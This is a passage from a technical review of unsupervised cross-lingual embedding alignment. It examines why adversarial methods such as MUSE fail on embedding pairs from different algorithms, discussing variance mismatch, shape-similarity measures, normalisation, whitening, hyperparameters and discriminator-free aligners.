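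Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) revised part of this account in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* ("isomorphic" here means having the same shape). They varied the amount of text and the length of training, and concluded that these, rather than differences between the languages, explain most of the variation in performance between language pairs. Spaces trained on little text or for a short time are less similar in shape, and become more similar with further training. But this cannot explain the English failures of 2018, because those samples were large enough for MUSE to align embeddings when the same algorithm produced both.

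### Why a rotation cannot fix a difference in spread

Suppose the source vectors have variance 4 along every axis and the target vectors have variance 9, both normally distributed around zero. Along one axis, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from source to target is

```
KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₂²) − 1/2
   = ln(3/2) + 4/18 − 1/2 ≈ 0.128 nats
```

That divergence is small, and a discriminator given only one coordinate would often be wrong. But divergences add up over independent dimensions, and over 300 dimensions the total is about 38 nats. The discriminator can tell the two spaces apart by vector length alone. Source vectors are about 35 long and target vectors about 52, with standard deviations of roughly 1.4 and 2.1, so a cut-off near 42 misclassifies fewer than one word in a million.

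Rotation cannot remove a difference in variance, because a cloud with variance 4 in every direction still has variance 4 after it is rotated. Retrieval can still be perfect: if each target vector is its source vector multiplied by 1.5, the identity matrix puts every word closest to its own partner. Retrieval was nearly perfect for the supervised maps on the 2018 pairs where adversarial training failed.

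This example does not mislead training, since all rotations look equally bad to the discriminator. It is also easy to cure by rescaling.

### How a wrong map can score better

A slightly different example does mislead training. Suppose the source vectors have variance 4 along each of the first 150 axes and 9 along each of the other 150. Each word's target vector is its source vector with the first 150 coordinates multiplied by 3/2 and the rest by 2/3. The target variances are then 9 and 4, the reverse of the source.

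The identity is still the right map, and Procrustes finds it, because the average of yxᵀ is 6 times the identity matrix. The cosine between a word and its partner is about 0.92, while the highest cosine among 200,000 wrong candidates rarely exceeds 0.25, so retrieval is almost perfect. But under this map the KL divergence between the clouds is about 52 nats, and a discriminator separates them easily. The orthogonal matrix that swaps the two blocks of axes gives the source exactly the target's distribution, so the adversarial loss reaches its best possible value, even though the matrix matches essentially no words correctly.

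Centring and length normalisation do not help here, since both clouds are already centred at zero and have the same typical length. Restarts do not help either, because the run with the best score is one of the runs that found a wrong alignment.

Two algorithms could produce a mild version of this difference if each gave more variance to different properties of words. Narrow context windows tend to emphasise grammatical role and wide ones topic, and the five algorithms of 2018 used windows of 2 to 15 words. But real clouds are lopsided and clustered, which gives the right map some advantage that the example leaves out. Experiments would be needed to show how these effects balance for MUSE's loss.

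If the map can also stretch the space, the wrong map no longer fits better than the right one, but it fits equally well. In the example, a matrix that stretches the first block and shrinks the second fits perfectly, but so does the swap. When both clouds are normally distributed, a map fits perfectly if it equalises the source variances, applies any rotation, and then rescales the result to the target's variances.

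### How well shape similarity predicts success

Most recent work measures shape with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does need paired samples. Take the same n items in both spaces, subtract each space's mean, and write down all the dot products between items in two n × n tables, K and L. Then

```
CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)
```

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the models arrange the items identically up to rotation and overall scale.

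Wang, Henderson and Merlo (2020), in *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings*, use another measure, the eigenvalue divergence, which they credit to Dubossarsky and colleagues. It compares the two lists of eigenvalues, e and f, without pairing any words:

```
EVD = Σ (log eₖ − log fₖ)²
```

If the eigenvalues are the variances along each cloud's principal axes, the two measures rate the examples above quite differently.

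| | Variance 4 against 9 on every axis | Variances 4 and 9 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.74 |
| Eigenvalue divergence | 197 | 0 |
| Supervised retrieval | perfect | almost perfect |
| Discriminator at the right map | wins | wins |
| Rotation with the lowest adversarial loss | none, all are equal | a wrong one |

Neither measure tracks what a discriminator can exploit. CKA ignores overall scale, and the eigenvalue divergence ignores which words vary along which axis.

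CKA predicts how well Wasserstein Procrustes works. Schnaus and colleagues aligned pairs of independently trained models from seven fields (medicine, biology, chemistry, materials science, astronomy, neuroscience and language) without using any paired examples. Across 14 kinds of model pair, the rank correlation between CKA and FOSCTTM was −0.82, and CKA explained 69% of the variance.

| Outcome | Kinds of pair | FOSCTTM | CKA |
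|---|---|---|---|
| Best aligned | sentence encoders; models of atomic forces; brain scans of different people; two pairs of single-cell assays | 0.000 to 0.209 | above 0.6 |
| Partly aligned | gene activity and surface proteins; human and mouse cells; tissue images and gene expression | 0.225 to 0.369 | 0.96 for the first |
| Near chance | six, including galaxy images with spectra and brain recordings with text | 0.475 to 0.574 | at most 0.25 |

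The evidence is more convincing for pairs with low CKA. All six pairs with little shared shape failed, although three of those CKA values come from fewer than 170 paired samples. High similarity did not guarantee success. The pair with a CKA of 0.96 still had a FOSCTTM of 0.225, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across random seeds, so something other than shape, as CKA measures it, made the search unreliable.

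In a comparison of four similarity measures on image and text encoders, CKA explained 73% of the variance and nearest-neighbour overlap explained 40%. Image and text models agree mostly on coarse clusters, so a measure based on each item's ten nearest neighbours tests for similarity at the scale where the models agree least. The word graphs of 2018 may have had the same weakness.

We cannot use CKA to predict whether unpaired alignment will work, because computing it requires paired data. Schnaus and colleagues describe predicting this from unpaired data as an open problem.

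A correlation across models could have another cause, such as better models being both more alike and easier to align. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing the similarity directly. They used seven configurations of image encoders and three text encoders on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and drew the training images and captions from separate halves. All the image encoders process the same images, so their vectors can be joined image by image and compressed into one pooled space. The text encoders' vectors can be pooled in the same way, and neither step uses image–caption pairs. The two pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the individual encoder pairs.

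Pooling made Wasserstein Procrustes much easier. With a single initialisation, it failed (FOSCTTM above 0.05) in 58 of 63 runs between individual encoders, but in only 3 of 105 runs on the pooled spaces. Reducing each encoder to the same 768 dimensions without pooling did not help. Adding poorly matched encoders to the pool lowered CKA to 0.60 and raised FOSCTTM to 0.203. Giving those encoders less weight restored CKA to 0.72 and FOSCTTM to 0.011.

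This suggests that the second and third explanations are partly the same. The search had a wider basin of convergence when the shapes were more similar, so a difference in shape can make the search fail even if no wrong map scores better on the objective than the correct one. However, only Wasserstein Procrustes benefited, and MUSE and vec2vec still failed on the pooled spaces.

### A test that separates search failure from objective mismatch

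Pooling also gave Yin and colleagues a better map for each encoder pair, so they could test directly whether the failures came from the search or the objective. They compared this map with the one that the ordinary search had found for that pair alone, scoring both with the objective that Wasserstein Procrustes maximises, the average cosine similarity of items under the best one-to-one matching. The better map should score higher if the search failed and lower if the objective was mismatched. The table covers the 103 runs for which they had stored maps.

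| Result of the ordinary search | Runs | FOSCTTM, ordinary map | FOSCTTM, pooled map | Objective, ordinary map | Objective, pooled map | Runs where the pooled map scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (0.05 or less) | 38 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.566 | 0.564 | 13 |
| Partial failure (0.05 to 0.3) | 48 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.538 | 0.547 | 44 |
| Near chance (above 0.3) | 17 | 0.405 | 0.017 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 2 |

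In 44 of the 48 partial failures, the better map scored higher on the objective, so these were search failures. After five more update steps, the pooled map scored higher in all 48. Five more steps barely changed the ordinary map's score, so the search was stuck.

In 15 of the 17 near-chance runs, the objective value favored the wrong map. All 15 used the same image encoder, iBOT-B, so they are not independent evidence of objective mismatch. In the other two runs, which used different image encoders, the objective value favored the better map. iBOT-B also had the lowest CKA with the text encoders, averaging 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the next lowest. The COCO evidence for mismatch is therefore consistent, but it comes from one unusual encoder.

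The mismatch there was also narrow. After five steps from the pooled map, the average objective was 0.522, slightly above the 0.520 of the wrong maps, although the pooled side still had the better objective in only 5 of the 17 runs. FOSCTTM worsened only to 0.035, so a map close to the right one can score about as well as the wrong one.

The mismatch is much larger on two other datasets, where Yin and colleagues compared the unpaired results with orthogonal maps fitted to known pairs. On radiology images and report sentences, the paired map had a FOSCTTM of 0.146 and an objective of 0.361, while the ordinary search ended near chance, with a FOSCTTM of 0.466 and an objective of 0.456. On molecules and their written descriptions, the paired map had a FOSCTTM of 0.056 and an objective of 0.271, while the search ended with a FOSCTTM of 0.510 and an objective of 0.522.

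They then started the search from the paired molecule maps. Five steps raised the objective from 0.271 to 0.471 and worsened the FOSCTTM from 0.056 to 0.188, and the map got worse for all 20 encoder pairs. A better starting point cannot solve this problem, because the search moves away from the right answer even when it starts there. Pooling did not solve it either. The paired map was better in the pooled molecule spaces, with a FOSCTTM of 0.020, but five steps worsened it to 0.107.

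The ordinary search failed on 15 of 25 pairs of English and Chinese sentence encoders, but the average objective was higher for the paired maps (0.324) than for the maps the search found (0.304). These failures look like search failures, and pooling fixed all of them. So alignment can fail because of the search when two languages have little in common, whereas for molecules and their descriptions the problem is the objective.

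All of these results concern Wasserstein Procrustes. Yin and colleagues did not train a discriminator on the maps they compared, and the two kinds of objective can disagree. In the example with swapped variances, partners are about 17 apart at the right map and unrelated words about 62. If both sets contain the same words, one-to-one matching therefore strongly favours the right map, while a discriminator favours the swap. If the sets have no items in common, as in the COCO test, every match is between unrelated items. The swap then gives larger dot products between the best matches, so the matching objective favours it too.

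The 2018 word embeddings are closer to the first case, since most words in one vocabulary have a counterpart in the other. Finding that the matching objective favours the right map on such pairs would therefore be weak evidence about MUSE's loss. Objective mismatch could affect adversarial training more often than these tests suggest.

### Several discriminators for several local maps

If one rotation cannot fit the whole space, several maps might each fit part of it. Wang and colleagues first tested how evenly a single map works across the space. They used MUSE without refinement to map English to French and to Chinese, divided the 50,000 most frequent English words into ten clusters, and measured translation accuracy in each. Accuracy varied widely between clusters for both languages, and in some clusters the map to Chinese did not work at all.

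They take this as evidence that the true relation is only piecewise linear, with a different linear map in each region. Uneven accuracy alone does not establish that, because a single linear map that is slightly wrong would also do worse in some regions than in others, and words in crowded regions are harder to translate with any map.

Their method starts from the single map W that MUSE finds:

1. Cluster the source words, with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
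2. Translate each target word back into the source language using the transpose of W, and put it in the cluster of its translation.
3. Give each cluster i its own map Wᵢ, starting from W.
4. Train each Wᵢ against two discriminators. One compares its output with the target words in the same cluster, and the other compares it with the target language as a whole.

The second discriminator is there to keep a local map out of local optima. A weight λ balances the two:

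```
loss of Wᵢ = λ · (whole-language loss) + (1 − λ) · (cluster loss)
λ = EVD(source cluster i, target cluster i) / EVD(source, target)
```

The map relies more on the whole-language discriminator when the two clusters are less alike. As written, the formula would give the cluster discriminator a negative weight if two clusters differed more than the two languages do.

Wang and colleagues report better word translation and cross-lingual document classification than with a single map, especially for distant languages. But the method depends on the first map being roughly right. Step 2 tolerates many wrong translations, because a wrong translation often belongs to the same cluster as the right one. When MUSE matches no words, as with the 2018 pairs, the target clusters could be close to arbitrary, and each local discriminator would train its map towards the wrong words. Those pairs also don't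 need local maps, since a single rotation fitted to known word pairs retrieves almost every word.

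## Whether settings or normalisation could explain the failure

The failure may also have occurred because the two embedding clouds had different centres or scales, or because MUSE's settings did not suit them. If so, a few lines of preprocessing or a better learning rate would have fixed the problem. GAN training is sensitive to such details, and Hartmann and colleagues tested some of them in 2018 and more in 2019.

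### How much of the difference comes from settings

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words on Wikipedia text, once with SGNS and once with GloVe. The SGNS vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction. The GloVe vectors did not, and each one's direction depended on how common its word was.

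The cone comes from the way SGNS trains. For each word and real neighbour, the algorithm draws S random words as false neighbours and updates the word's vector w by

```
change in w  ∝  (1 − σ₀)·c₀ − (σ₁·c₁ + ... + σ_S·c_S)
```

Each word also has a second vector, called its context vector. Here c₀ is the context vector of the real neighbour, c₁ to c_S are the context vectors of the random words, and each σ is the model's current probability that the pair is real. Early in training the dot products are near zero, so every σ is about ½. Each update then pulls the word vector towards c₀ with strength ½ and pushes it away from each of the S random words' context vectors with strength ½, and the word vectors as a group drift away from the context vectors. Mimno and Thompson varied S from 1 to 15, with ten random initialisations for each value. The vectors leaned more strongly towards their common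 mean as S rose, and the initialisation made no visible difference. Window size and the number of dimensions mattered much less.

How strongly the vectors lean towards their mean depends on the number of random words used per real word, as well as on the algorithm. In the 2018 experiment, CBOW used 25 random words per real one and fastText used 5, and their average inner products with the mean were 4.30 and 0.30 respectively. This fits the pattern that more random words produce a stronger lean, though Mimno and Thompson tested only skip-gram. The Hyperwords version of SGNS had an average of 0.0002, which means almost no lean. Two implementations of the same objective can therefore produce vector clouds that differ as much as those from two different algorithms.

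The five embeddings also differed in window size, in the number of random words, and in whether training skipped some occurrences of very common words (CBOW and fastText did, Hyperwords did not), so the phrase "different algorithms" does not fully describe how they differed. Hartmann and colleagues varied the training settings for fastText only, and they list neither the settings nor the scores. They conclude in their abstract that varying settings does not easily reproduce the failure. Grave and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, at least for a search without a discriminator. Their search from a random start did worse when only the window size differed than when the algorithm differed.

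The pair of Hyperwords embeddings is a much better control. Both were built from the same text, with the same two-word window, minimum word count of 100 and treatment of common words. Both were already normalised and centred near the origin. MUSE still matched no words, and differences in window, offset or overall scale can hardly explain this failure.

One setting does remain. The SVD method builds its vectors from a factorisation of the co-occurrence table, in which each axis i has a strength s_i, and multiplies the axis by s_i to the power p. The sum of squared coordinates along axis i is then

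```
s_i^(2p):   p = 1 gives s_i²,   p = 0.5 gives s_i,   p = 0 gives 1 for every axis
```

Hartmann and colleagues used p = 0.5, which leaves the cloud much wider along some axes than others. Scaling each word vector to length one afterwards changes these widths but does not make them equal. The choice of p therefore still affects how uneven the cloud is, and they tried only one value.

### What centring and normalising removed

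For the other pairs, Hartmann and colleagues normalised the vectors, centred them, or did both, and P@1 stayed at 0. If an offset or a difference in vector length had been the only obstacle, P@1 should have risen above 0 for at least some of these pairs.

This control is reported as covering "the remaining 14 embedding pairs", but five algorithms make only ten mixed pairs, and nine remain without the Hyperwords one. The number 14 fits if it includes the five same-algorithm pairs. But then normalising would have broken pairs that MUSE had aligned almost perfectly, and we could learn nothing about the mixed pairs from the control. The 14 is probably a counting error. The Hyperwords vectors were normalised from the start, and MUSE aligned each kind with itself almost perfectly, so MUSE can align at least some normalised English vectors.

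A second weakness is that one round of centring and normalising does not leave the vectors both centred and of length one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?*, point out that scaling vectors to length one can move their mean, and that subtracting the mean can change their lengths. Suppose a fifth of the words have a coordinate of +4 along some axis and the rest have −1, so that the mean is zero, and every word also has a perpendicular part of length 3, in directions that cancel out. The two groups have lengths 5 and 3.16. After scaling, their coordinates are 0.80 and −0.32, and the mean is −0.093. Repeating both steps brings the mean to −0.017, and a third round brings it to −0.003.

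Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the two steps, which they call Iterative Normalization, and prove that the process converges. They also prove that an orthogonal map can align two spaces exactly only if their mean vectors have the same length. The raw CBOW and GloVe vectors of 2018 do not meet this condition. The table gives word translation accuracy from English, in per cent, for Procrustes fitted to a dictionary of 5,000 source words.

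| Preprocessing | Japanese | Chinese | Turkish | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 32.5 | 44.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| One round of centring and scaling | 12.3 | 41.1 | 46.5 | 74.6 | 81.3 |
| Five rounds | 44.3 | 44.2 | 48.7 | 75.5 | 81.5 |

The Japanese result is the best evidence that preprocessing can turn a near-total failure into a usable map. One round of normalisation, apparently all that the 2018 control applied, recovered only a quarter of the gain. But without normalisation, even a map fitted to a dictionary failed for Japanese, whereas the maps fitted for the English pairs were already nearly perfect. For the English pairs, better preprocessing could therefore do little except make the best map easier for MUSE to find. Zhang and colleagues tested Iterative Normalization only with aligners that use a dictionary, so whether it helps an adversarial one is an open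 question.

The frequency patterns mentioned earlier also remain after normalisation. When Mimno and Thompson scaled their SGNS vectors to length one, the rarest and the most common words lay closest to the mean direction, and words of intermediate frequency lay furthest from it. In GloVe, the order of the frequency groups did not change.

### What the discriminator learns from word length

The 2019 follow-up gives a reason to be careful about using normalisation as a control. When Hartmann and colleagues scaled their fastText vectors to length one, 54 of the 60 MUSE runs failed, although supervised alignment was unaffected. Before scaling, either 27 or 33 runs had failed; the paper's text and results table disagree. Finnish went from one failure in ten runs to ten in ten, and Farsi from three to six.

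They reasoned that scaling puts all the words on a sphere, leaving only their density over the sphere to distinguish one rotation from another. Scaling mattered to MUSE, so it evidently used length as well as density. Grave and colleagues also mark the adversarial results in their comparison as coming from unnormalised vectors.

Vector length alone, as shown earlier, cannot determine how W should rotate the vectors, but length combined with direction can. Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Normalization of Language Embeddings for Cross-Lingual Alignment*, note that frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Length therefore acts as a rough label for word frequency, which the discriminator never sees. In an extreme case, the frequent half of a vocabulary might have long vectors pointing east and the rare half short vectors pointing west, in both languages. Only the correct rotation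 would then map long vectors onto long vectors. If every vector were scaled to length one, a half turn would fit just as well, even though it would map every frequent word onto a rare one.

Vector length is a useful label for word frequency only if both embeddings relate the two in the same way, as two fastText embeddings probably do. If the second embedding came from an algorithm that gives frequent words short vectors, the correct map would put long vectors on short ones, which a discriminator would detect at once, while the half turn would match the clouds perfectly. Length would therefore help MUSE align embeddings from the same algorithm but would mislead it when the algorithms differ in this way. This is only a possibility, because nobody has measured how much the relation between length and frequency differs across the five embeddings of 2018. It also cannot fully explain the failure,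 because the 2018 pairs still scored zero after scaling to length one, which removes the misleading label.

Together, the two experiments make the normalised 2018 runs hard to interpret for fastText, CBOW and GloVe, because normalising may have removed both an obstacle and a useful clue. Separating these effects requires a pair of embeddings trained with the same algorithm and given the same treatment, and only the Hyperwords embeddings have such a pair.

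### Width, batch size, learning rate and noise

Hartmann and colleagues also changed MUSE's own settings in 2019, again with fastText vectors for different languages.

| Change | Why they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wider discriminator | extra parameters can help training escape local optima | better and more stable for some languages, worse and less stable for others |
| Larger batches | less random fluctuation between steps | worse |
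| Learning rate up or down | larger or smaller random fluctuations | worse both ways |
| Starting W from the principal axes of the clouds | another aligner had needed this start | worse |
| 25% random vectors added to the data | to test robustness to noise | little change |

They concluded that MUSE's defaults are close to optimal. That is reasonable for the data they used, since Conneau and colleagues had developed MUSE on the same kind of vectors, but their result is weaker evidence about other embeddings. The gradient on W from a single word is proportional to the length of that word's vector, so longer vectors mean larger steps at the same learning rate. Hyperwords vectors have length 1 if normalised, whereas the CBOW vectors in the 2018 experiment must have had a typical length of at least 2.1, given how far their mean lay from the origin. A learning rate that suits one set of vectors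 could therefore be wrong for another.

In the 2018 experiments, MUSE used the same default settings on all five same-algorithm pairs and scored at least 0.992 on each, so the defaults work across the range of scales, cones and frequency patterns among the five algorithms. The failure must therefore come from combining two unlike clouds. A setting might still matter for such combinations. For example, a weaker discriminator might be slower to exploit a difference that no rotation removes. The 2019 trials used wider discriminators, so they do not test this possibility, and Hartmann and colleagues do not report trying narrower ones.

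The random vectors were a mild test. Hartmann and colleagues drew them from the smallest box that contains all the real vectors, and in 300 dimensions nearly all of that box is empty. If the 200,000 real vectors followed a spherical normal distribution, a random point in the box would be about 2.6 times as long as a typical word vector and would point in no particular direction. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the added vectors rarely entering the dictionary used for refinement. The experiment shows that MUSE can ignore random vectors far from the real ones. Adding noise to the word vectors themselves would be a harder test, and closer to the difference between embeddings from two algorithms.

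### vec2vec without tuning

The best evidence that settings matter comes from text encoders. Jha and colleagues removed parts of vec2vec one at a time on a single pair of encoders with different backbones, GTE to GTR. The comparison also includes the full method without hyperparameter tuning.

| | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank (of 8,192) | Mean cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec, tuned | 0.91 | 2.64 | 0.75 |
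| vec2vec, untuned | 0.00 | 4,012 | 0.50 |
| No map | 0.00 | 4,084 | 0.04 |

So the same networks, losses and data can give a nearly perfect translation or one no better than chance, depending on the settings the experimenter chooses. If that is true of vec2vec, tuning might also fix a score of zero from MUSE at its default settings.

The cosine of 0.50 could come from the target cloud's offset from the origin rather than from partial success at translation. Dar found that the mean vector makes up roughly 30 to 70% of the length of a text embedding. A translator that sent every passage to the target mean would therefore have an average cosine of about 0.3 to 0.7 with the true vectors, while ranking them at random. The untuned model may have learned only where the target cloud is.

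This row is limited evidence. Jha and colleagues do not say which settings they tuned, so it does not show what to change in MUSE. They also do not say how many random initialisations the row is based on. If the untuned result comes from one run, that run would probably have failed whether or not tuning makes a difference, since most runs across backbones also fell short in their stability test.

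Dar lists careful tuning among the costs of adversarial training. mini-vec2vec, which first centres the vectors and scales them to length one, gave good results over a wide range of settings. The need for careful tuning may therefore come more from adversarial training than from the embeddings.

### Whitening, the control that is missing

Centring equalises the means of two clouds and scaling equalises the lengths of their vectors. Neither equalises the covariance, which describes how widely the words spread along each direction and how the directions vary together. Whitening does. *SEMASIA* (2026) defines it as a linear step that gives a set of embeddings zero mean and identity covariance, and uses it before fitting maps to paired data. In the form given by *WhiteningBERT* (2021), with the embeddings as rows of a matrix E, it is

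```
Ê = (E − m) U D^(−1/2)
```

where m is the mean, and U and D hold the directions and sizes of the variation around it. *WhiteningBERT* also notes that whitening had already helped with mapping word embeddings between languages.

A discriminator can easily use a difference in covariance to tell source points from target points. *On a Novel Application of Wasserstein-Procrustes for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Learning* (2020) gives a thought experiment about MUSE in which all the target points lie on one axis. A good discriminator then correctly labels every point off the axis as a source point. In this example, adversarial training would find a different map from the rotation that brings the points closest to their partners.

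Whitening both sides would remove this clue at every rotation, because a source with covariance I still has covariance WIWᵀ = I after any orthogonal W, the same as the target. In the earlier example, where the two clouds had variances of 4 and 9 on opposite halves of the axes, whitening divides each axis by its standard deviation. This makes every word's source and target vectors identical, so the wrong map that swaps the axes loses its advantage.

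However, whitening does not favour the right map. It makes normally distributed clouds round, and every rotation of a round cloud fits equally well. Real clouds would still be clustered and lopsided, but whitening could remove information that MUSE needs, as scaling vectors to length one did in 2019.

Giving all directions the same spread could also amplify noise. In the nearest published experiment, Aboagye and colleagues limited the spread of a cloud along its widest directions and left the narrow ones alone. Their procedure, Spectral Normalization, sets a limit of β times the root-mean-square singular value and lowers any larger singular value (the spread along one principal direction) to that limit. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct translations rank near the top. Averaged over ten language pairs, Procrustes scored 0.386 after five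 rounds with β = 2. With β = 1, which evens out the spread more with every round, the score fell from 0.363 after one round to 0.317 after five. They found that giving all directions the same spread made the embeddings less useful, because the narrow directions are fairly noisy.

The moderate version also helped VecMap, an aligner that uses no dictionary or discriminator, raising its average over 28 language pairs from 0.375 to 0.410. So evening out the spread can help unpaired alignment, but the gain is modest and VecMap already worked without it.

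There appears to be no published run of MUSE or any other adversarial aligner on whitened vectors from different algorithms. Such a test would need same-algorithm pairs, whitened in the same way, as a control. If those pairs still aligned and the mixed pairs began to, covariance would be a large part of the explanation. If the same-algorithm pairs failed too, whitening would have removed information that MUSE relies on. A random rotation after whitening would also be wise, because the formula above places each cloud's principal axes on the same coordinates. With W starting at the identity, whitening alone would therefore change the starting map as well as the covariance.

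### Where the settings explanation still stands

The Hyperwords pair rules out the simplest explanation, that the failure comes from a shift or a difference in vector length that preprocessing would have removed. MUSE's training settings could still be the cause, because the published trials of width, batch size and learning rate all used the same embedding algorithm on both sides.

In 2019, Hartmann and colleagues kept the default settings for their main comparison because reliable tuning is impossible without known translations. That rule is right for judging an unpaired method, but a study of why one fails need not follow it. An experimenter could search MUSE's settings on a mixed English pair for those with the highest P@1. If the best settings aligned the pair, the 2018 zeros would be a tuning problem, though a user without a dictionary might not be able to solve it. Each setting would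 need several random seeds. If MUSE succeeded at vec2vec's rate of one run in five, 14 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success, so searching twenty settings would take 280 runs for each pair.

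## Whether methods without a discriminator fail on the same pairs

Another way to find out why adversarial training fails on a pair is to run an aligner without a discriminator on the same two embedding spaces. If it finds the map, the spaces contain enough information and adversarial training failed to use it. If every aligner fails, the problem itself may be too hard. The existing evidence is hard to interpret because researchers have seldom compared methods on the English pairs where MUSE scored zero, and the aligners without a discriminator differ from one another as much as they differ from MUSE.

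### How the other methods work

Wasserstein Procrustes, which alternates between matching points and refitting an orthogonal map, needs a starting map. Matching a whole vocabulary at every step would be too slow, so Grave and colleagues draw 500 words from each vocabulary, match them, take a gradient step on the map and project the result back onto the orthogonal matrices. They double the batch size twice during training. With plain nearest-neighbour lookup, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,600 words raised English–Spanish P@1 from 68.5% to 76.3% and the running time from under two minutes to 22.

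Gromov-Wasserstein matching needs no starting map, because it never compares a source vector with a target vector. It compares similarities inside one cloud with similarities inside the other. Let K_X(i, i′) be the dot product of source items i and i′, K_Y the same for target items, and π(i) the target item matched with i. The method looks for the matching π that maximises

```
Σ K_X(i, i′) · K_Y(π(i), π(i′))   over all pairs i, i′
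```

Rotating either cloud leaves every dot product unchanged, so the arbitrary axes do not matter. Suppose the similarities among source items are 0.6 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C, and those among target items are 0.1 for 1 and 2, 0.3 for 1 and 3, and 0.6 for 2 and 3. Matching A with 2, B with 3 and C with 1 pairs equal similarities, and their products sum to 0.46, counting each pair of items once. Matching A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3 gives 0.27. Once the matching is known, Procrustes gives the map.

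The drawback is the size of the search. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, and no known algorithm solves the general problem quickly. In mini-vec2vec, Dar avoids this by matching a few cluster centres instead of thousands of items:

1. Centre each cloud and scale its vectors to length one.
2. Run k-means, which divides a cloud into groups and returns the centre of each, separately on the two clouds, with 20 groups in each.
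3. Compute the cosine similarities between the centres within each cloud, and find the matching of centres under which the two tables agree best. The solver starts from some matching and swaps centres as long as that raises the score. Dar runs it 30 times and keeps the best result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times, and describe every passage by its cosine similarity to each of the 600 centres. Because the centres are matched, descriptions from the two clouds are comparable.
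5. For each source passage, average the 50 target passages with the most similar descriptions, and fit Procrustes to these artificial pairs.
6. Refine the map by applying it to a sample of 10,000 passages, averaging the 50 nearest target vectors of each, refitting Procrustes and moving W halfway to the new solution. After 50 to 100 rounds, finish with one similar round that uses 500 cluster centres.

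The averages in steps 5 and 6 replace exact partners, which do not exist when the two sides have no text in common.

GeoWarP, from Schnaus and colleagues, still starts from clusters but uses 30 of them and a stronger solver. It then matches individual items one to one in blocks of 10,000 and runs 100 rounds of Wasserstein Procrustes.

### The nearest test on word embeddings

In the experiment closest to the English pairs of 2018, Grave and colleagues aligned a skip-gram embedding with a CBOW embedding and reached an accuracy of 0.985 from a convex start, against 0.59 from a random one. They ran no adversarial method on these pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether MUSE would have failed there. The task was also somewhat easier than the 2018 one because both embeddings were trained with the same toolkit, and the comparison used the first 10,000 words of each, all of which had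 an exact counterpart.

They also fitted Procrustes to the known pairs and measured the remaining distance. It was 6.1 when only the random seed differed, 7.9 for different text, 11.2 for different context windows and 16.0 for different algorithms. The accuracy of the random start did not follow this order, since it was lower for different windows (0.39) than for different algorithms. Grave and colleagues say the random start sometimes converges on easy pairs, so these accuracies may average successful and failed runs.

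The convex start is itself a form of Gromov-Wasserstein matching. It minimises

```
‖K_X P − P K_Y‖²
```

over matrices P whose entries are not negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. If P is a strict one-to-one matching, minimising this is the same as maximising the Gromov-Wasserstein score. Allowing fractional matches makes the problem convex, but the solution may then be useless. If both clouds have their mean exactly at the origin, the matrix that matches every word equally with every other word reaches the minimum of zero, and gives Procrustes nothing to work with. In their translation experiments, Grave and colleagues solved the problem for the 2,500 most frequent words only, whose mean need not be zero even after they centred the whole vocabulary.

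They compared their method with MUSE, an adversarial method, on translation between English and Spanish, French, German and Russian, where MUSE already worked. They copied MUSE's scores from its paper. After the same kind of refinement, their P@1 was between 0.3 points lower and 1.4 points higher than MUSE's across the eight directions. Before refinement, the gap was wider in some directions (78.0% against 71.2% from French to English) and absent in others. On easy pairs, then, having a discriminator makes little difference.

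### The comparison of 2019

Hartmann and colleagues made the first controlled comparison on hard pairs, translating into English from six languages on which MUSE was known to be unstable. Published aligners combine a first step, which finds a rough map, with a refinement step, and each group of researchers had changed both. Hartmann and colleagues therefore gave every first step the same Procrustes refinement. They compared four:

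- MUSE's GAN.
- Iterative closest point, by Hoshen and Wolf, which matches each mapped vector with its nearest target vector, refits the map and repeats.
- Gromov-Wasserstein matching on a subsample of words, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.
- The first step of VecMap, by Artetxe and colleagues, which sorts each word's similarities to other words into a list and matches words whose lists are alike.

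The table gives the best P@1 of ten runs in per cent and the number of runs that failed (P@1 below 2%).

| Language | GAN, best run | VecMap start, best run | GAN, failed runs | VecMap start, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 27.5 | 1.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Farsi | 40.9 | 40.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Finnish | 58.9 | 60.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Latvian | 33.2 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Turkish | 60.6 | 59.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 51.3 | 0.3 | 9 | 10 |
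| Average | 45.4 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5 |

The other two methods failed in every run. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that GANs, though unstable, have the most potential.

That conclusion depends on taking each method's best run. VecMap's initialization never failed on three languages and always failed on the other three, for 30 failures in 60 runs, compared with 33 for the GAN. A single run of either method was therefore about equally likely to succeed. The paper describes all the other methods as less stable than the GAN, which is true of the scores before refinement but not of VecMap's scores after it.

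The failure counts are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives six failures for Estonian, seven for Latvian and one for Turkish, which would make the GAN's total 27 instead of the table's 33. The lower total fits the paper's remark that fewer than half of the runs failed. With 27 failures, the GAN would be slightly more reliable than VecMap's initialization instead of slightly less.

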